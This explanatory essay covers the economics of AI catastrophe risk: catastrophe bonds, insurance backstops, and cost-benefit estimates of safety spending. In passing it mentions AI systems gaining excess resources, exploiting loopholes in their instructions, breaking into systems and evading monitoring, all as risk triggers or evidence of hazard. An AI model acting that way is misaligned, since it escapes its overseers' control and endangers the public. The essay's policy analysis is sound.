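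Leung and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a standard checklist for whether a risk is insurable. The failure of a widely used model does not meet three of the six conditions because the losses aren't independent, they have no clear upper limit, and no price suits both insurers and buyers.

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. That seems likely for ordinary failures, though the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because most of the claims paid so far each came from a single firm's mistake.

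Trout and colleagues expect that a disaster costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Afterwards, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require such cover, so large building projects and commercial flights halted until the government stepped in. Insurers may therefore be able to pay for one disaster of that size but then leave their customers without cover for the next.

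Today's AI policies are far smaller than a catastrophic loss. A $50 million policy would pay a quarter of 1% of a $20 billion loss. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if they share data on incidents and learn to test AI systems before covering them. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which would gain from a larger AI insurance market.

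### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors, such as hedge funds, to cover losses from a disaster. Suppose an AI company, the bond's sponsor, wants $400 million of cover for three years. It sets up a separate company to issue the bond to investors, and a trust holds their $400 million in safe assets. Each year the AI company pays the investors a coupon, which is its premium. If the event defined in the contract as the trigger happens within the three years, some or all of the $400 million pays for the damage and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back.

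An insurer can go bankrupt in a disaster, but investors in a catastrophe bond put up all the money at the start. This makes the bond expensive, because $400 million of cover requires $400 million of capital. The insurer with 10,000 independent customers covered $10 billion with a third as much capital.

The figures in Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest a price. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the money each year. They then add a further 4 to 6 times the expected loss, because investors charge more for risks they understand poorly. That gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Taking 12%, the example looks like this:

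| | A year |
|---|---|
| Coupon the AI company pays | $48 million |
| Expected payout (2% of $400 million) | $8 million |
| Loading | $40 million |
| Chance that the bond pays nothing | 98% |

The loading is 83% of the premium, compared with roughly half for monthly stock index puts before 2012. The company would break even only if the disaster happened about once every eight years, and it has a 94% chance of paying $144 million over three years and receiving nothing. The growth test that justified the merchant's shipping insurance would justify paying this much only to cover a loss that would destroy more than 99% of the buyer's wealth.

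An AI catastrophe could cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for. A company can't lose more than it owns, so most of the damage beyond that point falls on the victims or on taxpayers. The company's owners therefore have little reason to pay a high price for insurance against that damage. This is the main argument for making such insurance compulsory.

### Two designs for AI bonds

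Reti and Weil propose that the leading AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Companies might buy the cover voluntarily, or regulators could make it a condition of a licence, as they do for nuclear plants. According to his AI Frontiers profile, Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he could gain if the proposal is adopted.

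Part of each company's coupon would depend on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index, which independent assessors would build from safety tests and audits, so safer companies would pay less. At the size Reti and Weil propose, though, the reward would be small. If a good score cut the coupon from 14% to 10% on $100 million of cover, the company would save $4 million a year. In the earlier example, delaying a model by six weeks cost a large company $115 million in sales. Reti and Weil think the market could grow tenfold within years, but even a $40 million saving wouldn't pay for that delay, though it might pay for cheaper measures such as more outside testing.

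They consider three kinds of trigger:

- **Damages awarded by a court.** This is accurate but slow, and victims might wait years.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. This is quick, but it's hard to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
- **Total losses from AI across the industry.** This avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but it also spreads the cost of one company's carelessness over the others.

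Reti and Weil suggest a mixture, in which a technical failure moves the money into a holding account and a court ruling then releases it. This would ensure the money was still there at the end of a trial, but victims wouldn't get it any sooner.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a bond that would pay for harm from today's AI systems, for example when a model exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps giving false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would issue its own bond and set its own conditions for a payout. Auditors would rate the developer's safety practices, and victims would receive the money directly.

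They use a simple model to show how the price could reward safety. An investor can put $1 in a safe asset and get back *r*, or buy the bond and get back *R*, unless the trigger is met, in which case the investor loses everything. If *p* is the chance of that as investors see it, and *a* measures how strongly they dislike risk, competition pushes the bond's return to the point where both choices are equally attractive:

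(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*)

For example, suppose the safe asset pays 4% and *a* is 1. If investors think the trigger has a 4% chance of being met, the bond has to pay 11.9%. If the developer convinces them the chance is 2%, the bond has to pay only 7.8%.

The developer can get the same saving by writing a narrower trigger. A bond that paid only if an AI system shut down three national power grids on the same day would cost little and protect almost nobody. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand higher returns for badly written triggers. That should discourage vague triggers, but investors lose money only when the bond pays, so they have no reason to object to one that is too hard to meet. A regulator, or someone else acting for the likely victims, would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

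### What happened to the pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how much depends on the conditions that trigger a payout. In January 2015, after a deadly Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, promoted the idea as a way to draw private investors into fighting pandemics (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). In 2017, the bank arranged $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries through bonds and similar contracts with insurers, and donors paid the premiums.

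Investors in pandemic bonds earned high returns. The safer bonds paid 6.5 percentage points above Libor, then a standard interest rate, and the riskier ones paid 11.1 points above, according to AXA IM's *Pandemic bonds*.

Covid was one of the diseases covered, but the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists several conditions for a payout. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, the eligible countries had to have at least 250 deaths in total, more than one of them had to have at least 20, and cases had to be growing exponentially. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Almost a month later, the firm that checked the conditions ruled that growth in the eligible countries was still too slow, Gulf Times reported. On 17 April the firm announced that the outbreak had met all the conditions. The World Bank divided up the money on 27 April, nearly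 four months after China reported the outbreak, and the last of it reached the countries by 30 September.

The contracts paid out $195.84 million, less than half the cover. The riskier contracts paid their full $150 million, but the safer ones could pay out at most 16.67% of their value for a coronavirus, which came to about $46 million of their $275 million. Split among 64 countries, the payout averaged about $3 million each.

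The donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over three years, and the countries they were helping received almost twice as much. The World Bank points out that these countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, so the money came fairly early in their own epidemics. But a bond that pays out only after hundreds of deaths can't help contain an outbreak at the start, and the rules didn't allow the money to be spent on preparedness. The World Bank did not renew the cover when it ended in July 2020.

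### Could an AI bond do better?

A trigger for an AI bond would probably be harder to design than the triggers for pandemic bonds were. Health agencies already counted cases and deaths, but there are no such counts for AI disasters. Leung and colleagues say this is why nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond. An outage or a model's withdrawal is easy to observe, but it may have little to do with how much damage anyone suffers.

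Disputes over payment could take years. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. The case, over about $1.4 billion, ended in a settlement in January 2024. An AI bond would also require proof that AI caused the harm, and the developer claiming the money might hold the evidence.

The price would also be a guess. Reti and Weil's 2% is their own estimate, and there are no past losses to check it against. If the true figure were 0.2%, a company paying 12% would be paying 60 times the expected loss. If it were 10%, the same coupon would leave investors almost nothing for taking the risk. Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, this would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume, but investors might also refuse simply because they didn't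 understand the bond.

Investors also have reason to be wary because an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall sharply, so they would lose money on the bond and on their shares at the same time. Most catastrophe bonds cover earthquakes and hurricanes, which have little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset the added risk by betting against technology shares. Such a bet tends to lose money in quiet years, as stock market crash protection does, and investors would want a higher coupon to pay for it.

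Trout and colleagues see only a limited role for catastrophe bonds. These bonds provide about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market, and an AI bond would still need the costly testing that insurers need. Even a fast payout can't undo the harm from the worst disasters.

### Putting a government behind the industry

Electric companies refused to build nuclear plants in the 1950s without insurance, and insurers wouldn't cover a large accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of an accident among insurers, the nuclear industry and the government. CSIS suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

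| Who pays | Nuclear accident | AI catastrophe, as CSIS outlines it | Cost in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | The first $500 million or so | Roughly the first $500 million | A premium |
| The whole industry | About $13 billion more, which all the operators pay after the accident | A pool in the low tens of billions | None, unless companies pay in advance |
| The government | Anything beyond that, if Congress provides it | Anything beyond that | None in the accounts |

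Nuclear operators pay most of the industry's share only after an accident, so that part has no yearly bill to cancel during years without accidents. Each operator can also be charged for another company's accident, which gives it a reason to care how the others run their plants. Friedman (2025) has proposed something similar for AI, making companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they watch each other.

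Collecting money from the whole industry after an accident, as the US does for nuclear power, may work less well for AI. The US has about a hundred reactors, so $13 billion comes to roughly $130 million each. If five AI developers had to find $20 billion, each would owe $4 billion just when investors and customers were abandoning the industry, and some might be unable to pay. Collecting the money in advance would solve that problem, but it would bring back the yearly bill.

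CSIS also admits that an AI accident is much harder to define than a nuclear one. Reactors are in known locations and one agency regulates them, whereas a faulty AI model could be in use at thousands of companies at once. CSIS therefore wants a national database of AI incidents first, and a law that settles in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes the licensed safety inspectors that CSIS also recommends, funded this work.

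A government backstop has an expected cost even if it is never used and, as CSIS says, ends up costing nothing. If there were a 1% chance each year of a disaster that left the government with a $100 billion bill, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year. The government probably carries much of this risk already, because it could hardly refuse to help after a disaster, so the choice is whether to charge for it. The US backstop for terrorism insurance has in practice been a subsidy, according to Trout and colleagues, and there is some evidence that it made the people it protects less careful. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government a little money.

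*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes charging AI developers a compulsory fee that rises with the risk they create. Because there are no past losses to base an estimate on, officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward experts whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy. But high estimates would raise developers' fees, so the reward for honesty would have to be worth more to them than a lower fee.

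### Would insurers make AI companies safer?

Insurers might do more good by preventing disasters than by paying for them. An insurer that would lose money in an accident has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. Insurers have done this before. In 1894 they founded a laboratory to test electrical equipment. After employers in the United States became liable for injuries at work, insurers' inspectors and engineers helped halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945.

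Insurance can also increase harm, because people who have it may take less care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm on balance only if customers are already taking too little care and the insurer can correct this. He thinks AI developers clearly meet the first condition, because they are racing for market share, competitors benefit from much of their safety research, and young companies tend to underestimate the risk of rare disasters.

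The second condition is the difficult one. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurance largely failed to make firms more secure. Insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and they may have helped finance attackers by routinely covering ransom payments. Some also provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked firm, in case the findings showed negligence.

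Trout agrees that a broad requirement to buy insurance could repeat these mistakes. He recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and pushes the main developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Developers then couldn't shop around for the least demanding insurer. He would also stop companies from meeting the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries, since that only moves money within the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered such subsidiaries. Trout doesn't expect a mutual to form unless governments intervene.

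Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. By the 1970s, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. With a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. The insurers turned out to be much closer, although they had very little data.

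One success doesn't show that insurers could do the same for AI. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model. Trout answers that testers can attack a working AI system cheaply and repeatedly, which nobody can do to a reactor. But a new model can make last year's tests out of date, and CSIS notes that insurers can't examine the most powerful models when developers restrict access to them.

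An insurer also has no financial reason to reduce losses above its policy limit. If the limit is $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one. Trout and colleagues hope that measures against smaller accidents, such as tighter security and closer monitoring, would also make uninsurable ones less likely.

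## How much is it worth paying each year?

If an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and protection that averts a fifth of it is worth up to $20 billion a year. Governments spend far less than that on such protection today. Some economists would spend 1% of national income or more, because a disaster that kills everyone would cost far more than $10 trillion. All these figures depend on how much danger each dollar removes, and nobody has measured that.

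### The break-even rule

Protection is worth buying if

annual hazard × loss × share of the loss averted > yearly cost.

The share averted covers both prevention and preparedness. A programme that cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.8% averts 20% of the expected loss, and so does one that leaves the hazard at 1% and cuts the damage by 20%.

| Annual hazard | Loss | Share averted | Most it is worth paying a year |
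|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 trillion | 20% | $20 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | 20% | $2 billion |
| 3% | $10 trillion | 20% | $60 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | 20% | $200 million |
| 1% | $100 trillion | 20% | $200 billion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | 2% | $2 billion |

The three numbers are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If each number is three times too high, the answer is 27 times too high.

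The best budget is usually well below the ceiling the rule gives, because the first billions go to the most useful measures. Suppose that spending *x* billion dollars a year averts a share of the $10 trillion loss equal to 20% × (1 − e^(−*x*/5)). The first $5 billion then averts 12.6% of the loss, and the next $5 billion averts another 4.7%. The best budget is about $7 billion a year, because each dollar beyond that averts less than a dollar of loss on average. That budget averts an average of $15 billion of loss a year.

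Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces break-ins, a firm should never spend more on computer security than about 37% of the expected loss, and often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents. It warns that an organisation that can't reconstruct what its agents did can't estimate the harm they might do, so it can't tell whether it is paying too much to control them.

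The rule also counts every dollar of loss equally. A buyer who could lose most of their wealth should pay more than the rule allows, as the merchant with one ship did.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a disaster that kills everyone. It starts from the figure of about $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. Agencies get this figure from what people pay, or demand in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

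By that measure, a person should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

In 2020, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, to avoid Covid, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. He had earlier estimated, with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, that Americans would have given up as much as 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

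These sums assume that the money removes the risk, but spending on AI safety might remove only some of it. Jones therefore writes the risk of extinction as

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*),

where *x* is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α sets how quickly it does so. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, it arrives once, ten years from now, and money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

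In the baseline, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
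| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, he also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations, even though they gave no weight to future generations.

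The best spending was zero in the 33% of cases where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Either lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% or cutting the effectiveness of the spending to a fifth would be enough to make the best spending zero.

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, Gilson reports. The world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*.

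### A problem with the arithmetic

Jones's results are hard to reconcile with the value he places on a life. In the baseline, the country spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, and each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' consumption, so the calculation counts the benefit of ten years' spending and the cost of only one. The 15.8% would make sense if one year of spending at that rate bought the whole reduction in risk.

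In a rough recalculation, corrected to include the cost of every year of spending, the spending is worthwhile in only about one in six of Jones's simulated cases, instead of two in three. If the risk could be as high as 10%, a range he also tries, it is worthwhile in about half.

Jones's conclusion could still be right, but only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than in his baseline. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person in total, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.09 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, but only about a sixtieth if it is 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that he cites.

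In slides from August 2025, Jones called a smaller sum, a third of 1% of GDP or about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. To be worth the money, that spending would need to cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points over the decade. Economists can't determine whether $1 trillion over ten years could do that, because it depends on what AI safety research and regulation can achieve.

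### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion for a much smaller budget. They use the method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution to evaluate a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

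Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years, and they discount it by 7% a year. These assumptions reduce the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of it goes to Americans alive today.

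They deliberately chose most of these numbers to be unfavorable to their case. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The 0.1-point figure is still a judgement. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Under their other assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the cautious version leaves little room for error. They also expect each dollar to reduce risk by about 12 times as much as Jones's baseline does. If Jones's baseline is right about effectiveness, their package fails the test.

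Most of the package's money goes to pandemic defences, which have little to do with AI models. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade.

The pandemic defences can be justified without the 0.1 points. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, by an estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. If the defences cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8%, they are worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they would cost. This calculation applies the break-even rule to a hazard taken from history instead of a survey, and it is the firmest one here. It supports defences that would also help against an epidemic started with an AI model's assistance.

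Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. A government that gave enormous weight to everyone who might ever live would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay roughly what the protection is worth to them.

If the same 0.1 points cost $1 trillion, the United States shouldn't pay for it alone under the paper's cautious assumptions, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

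### What critics dispute

The economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should spend significantly more on AI risk, but doubts that Jones's benchmarks show how much. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she notes that car accidents and Covid are dangers to individuals, and that adding up individual lives may not capture how people value everyone's survival. Covid precautions also mostly protected the people who took them, whereas a country that pays to make AI safer protects every other country too, whether or not they pay.

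Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, which can also destroy a city or end civilisation. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defence since 2015 and guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating impact. Each American's risk of being killed by one was originally about 2.4 in a million a year, so halving it would save about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years. That is about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values the years a person would have left after a decade.

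In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Europe spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. This suggests that a government might pay only a tenth of the benchmark even for a danger with a tested remedy and public support. It doesn't prove that people value survival less than Jones assumes, since they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier expects AI to be harder, because countries could profit from developing it faster while others hold back.

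Another objection is that more spending could increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) says that many people who work on AI risk already accuse each other of increasing it, and worries that $100 billion a year would do net harm. If so, the share averted is negative, and no hazard is high enough to justify the spending. This is a reason to expand a budget in steps and check the results, which is possible for testing and monitoring but much harder for research that might produce benefits in ten years.

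*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions whether a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, and argues that work like Jones's assumes it would. Jones's simulations partly allow for this doubt by including risks close to zero.

Protection can also cost more than its budget if it slows AI down. In earlier work, which he summarises in the August 2025 slides, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Fairly cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, by curing diseases such as cancer and heart disease, even they would accept a risk of about 25%, because they already face a high risk of dying from other causes. If AI is that useful, a long delay would mean more deaths as well as lost sales, and the break-even rule has to count both.

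### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

The break-even rule works for one modest programme, but it can give the wrong answer when a society faces several catastrophes and averting each would take a large part of its income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this with a simple example in *Averting catastrophes*.

In a simple example, two disasters will certainly happen later unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, and preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Consuming an amount *c* has a value of −1/*c*, so each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Society adds the value now to the value later, and a total closer to zero is better.

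| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

If preventing each of two disasters costs 35% of consumption, each is worth preventing on its own, because society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one while the other still threatened. But after paying to prevent one, society is poorer and would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to prevent the other, so it should prevent only one.

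The other disaster also raises the value of preventing the first. This would be worth 33% of consumption if the first disaster were the only threat, but it is worth 40% when both threaten, because a society that may be poor later has more reason to protect what it will have.

Martin and Pindyck then made rough estimates for seven dangers, including a pandemic, a climate catastrophe and nuclear terrorism, but not AI. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though preventing each of these on its own is worth more than it costs. Martin and Pindyck stress that the numbers are speculative, so the lists matter less than how much they change with one assumption. The combined cost of preventing many small dangers can also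 make it not worthwhile to prevent a large one.

The simple rule is good enough at the budgets governments now give to AI, because a programme that costs 0.1% of GDP leaves a country about as rich as before, but spending Jones's 8% would make it noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, found that avoiding major pandemics alone is worth 10% or more of yearly consumption, and a country can't pay for many programmes on that scale.

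Defences such as disease surveillance, which work against several dangers, are better value than they appear when each danger is assessed separately. Martin and Pindyck account for this by treating dangers that share a remedy as a single danger.

### What quiet years teach about the hazard

A long quiet period should lower anyone's estimate of the hazard, but only slowly. Suppose a government thinks the hazard is either 2% or 0.1% a year, and that these are equally likely. A quiet decade has an 82% chance if the hazard is 2% and a 99% chance if it is 0.1%. To update, multiply each starting probability by the chance of what happened and divide by the total. The probability that the hazard is 2% falls from 50% to

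(0.5 × 0.817) ÷ (0.5 × 0.817 + 0.5 × 0.990) = 45%.

| Quiet years so far | Chance that the hazard is 2% | Average estimate of the hazard | Most it is worth paying to avert 20% of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.05% | $21 billion a year |
| 10 | 45% | 0.96% | $19 billion |
| 20 | 41% | 0.87% | $17 billion |
| 50 | 28% | 0.63% | $13 billion |
| 100 | 13% | 0.34% | $7 billion |

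After ten years without a catastrophe, the government should cut the most it is willing to pay by about 9%. Cancelling the programme would require other evidence.

A disaster would change the estimated hazard much more than a run of quiet years would. A 2% annual hazard makes a disaster 20 times as likely as a 0.1% hazard does, so a disaster in the first year would raise the probability of the higher hazard from 50% to 95%. Ten quiet years afterwards would lower it only to 94%.

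Smaller incidents can help estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley rely on near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and on trends in technology, because no catastrophe on the scale they consider has ever happened. For AI, a record of agents that broke into systems or evaded monitoring is probably better evidence about the hazard than the absence of a catastrophe.

### When the hazard changes

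The table assumes a constant hazard, but the hazard from AI probably depends on what AI systems can do. If so, quiet years with weak systems are little evidence about the risk in years with strong ones. Suppose the annual hazard either stays at 0.1% or jumps to 2% after ten years at 0.1%. Ten quiet years at the start are equally likely in both cases, so observing them doesn't help us tell which case we are in.

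Experts expect the risk to rise if AI models become more skilled. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist's estimate is 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reach several skill thresholds, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss rises from $3 billion to $15 billion a year.

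*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. This assumes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. Measures that averted a fifth of those deaths would be worth up to $20 billion a year.

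The two estimates of the extra loss, $12 billion and $100 billion, differ mostly because they assume epidemics of different sizes. The specialists were asked about epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, while the 12,000 expected deaths in the other estimate imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Both hazards are based on judgement, but both rise roughly five- to sevenfold. If a government sets its budget only once, based on that year's hazard, the budget could soon be far too small.

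The hazard can also fall. Shulman and Thornley think the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, but that better preparation by then could offset some of the increase in risk.

### How flood insurance buyers learn

People don't seem to update this slowly. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood insurance purchases in US communities before and after floods that the president declared disasters. The federal programme doesn't raise a household's price because of a flood, so a jump in purchases shows a change in people's beliefs about flood risk, or at least in how much they are thinking about it.

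After a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by as much as 9% and then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. A second flood produced the same jump and decline.

Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have changed owners' estimates of flood risk very little. Gallagher simulated owners who used every flood since 1958, and their estimates couldn't reproduce the pattern. Simulated owners who gave less weight to older floods fitted it much better. The American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016) reports that in the county-level data, purchases returned to normal after about 15 years, and that owners who remembered every flood would have taken about 15 years longer.

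Some of this decline comes from people moving away. Purchases faded faster where the population was growing, and newcomers may never have heard of the flood. The effect is the same for a government, because its officials and voters also change over time.

Sharing a television market with a flooded community mattered more than being close to it. Communities that stayed dry but were in the same television market also bought more insurance, and their increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. It made no difference whether the two places had similar flood histories. An AI disaster abroad might likewise raise support for preparedness because people saw it on the news, even if it revealed nothing about the danger at home.

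The increase in insurance purchases after a disaster doesn't always fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025) found in *Learning from experience* that after one large flood, the increase vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but lasted just outside it. A plausible reason is that owners inside the zone already knew they were at risk, while those outside learned it from the flood. If that is right, a disaster has the longest effect on people who thought they were safe.

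### Why option prices can't supply the number

Investors can roughly estimate the chance of a stock market crash from the prices of put options, as MSCI did in April 2020. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction this way, because no one would be left to collect on a contract that pays after extinction. A buyer would pay nothing for such a contract whether the chance was 0.01% or 10%.

The opposite contract, which pays $100 if people are still here in 2050, doesn't help either. It is worth about the same as an ordinary safe bond, since a bond also pays only if there is someone to collect. Its price would therefore be nearly the same at any probability of extinction.

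Option prices could give some information about the risk of an AI disaster that hurt companies but left markets working. But a put option on technology shares pays out after any large fall, including one caused by a recession or disappointing profits, so its price reflects many risks besides AI. The price would also be less informative about worse disasters, because people would expect the seller to be less able to pay.

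Estimates of the hazard have to come from surveys, models and judgement. A buyer who doesn't trust any single estimate can calculate how high the hazard would have to be for a given programme to break even. The table uses a $10 trillion loss.

| Programme | Yearly cost | Break-even hazard if it averts 1% of the loss | Break-even hazard if it averts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI testing centre | $10 million | 0.01% | 0.001% |
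| The British, US and EU testing bodies | $110 million | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | $40 billion | 40% | 4% |
| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion | None is high enough | 31% |

The small programmes easily pass the break-even test. If the US centre averted 1% of the loss, it would break even at an annual disaster probability of 0.01%. The AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave about that probability for a far worse disaster over the next 12 months. For a $10 trillion disaster, the two large programmes would break even only at an annual probability that few forecasters would defend. They make sense only against a disaster that kills a large part of the population, which would cause losses of hundreds or thousands of trillions of dollars and whose probability is hardest to know.

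## What keeps protection funded through quiet years?

Protection lasts longest when somebody would have to defend in public a decision to stop it. The Dutch pay for flood defences from a fund budgeted about 14 years ahead, and they keep extending that budget although their last great sea flood was in 1953. Other arrangements have held up less well. The US Congress set aside ten years of funding for treatments against biological attack, then moved 41% of it elsewhere, and many American homeowners don't buy the flood insurance the law requires them to have. AI preparedness still depends mostly on budgets that governments can change each year and promises that companies can withdraw.

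### Money set aside for many years

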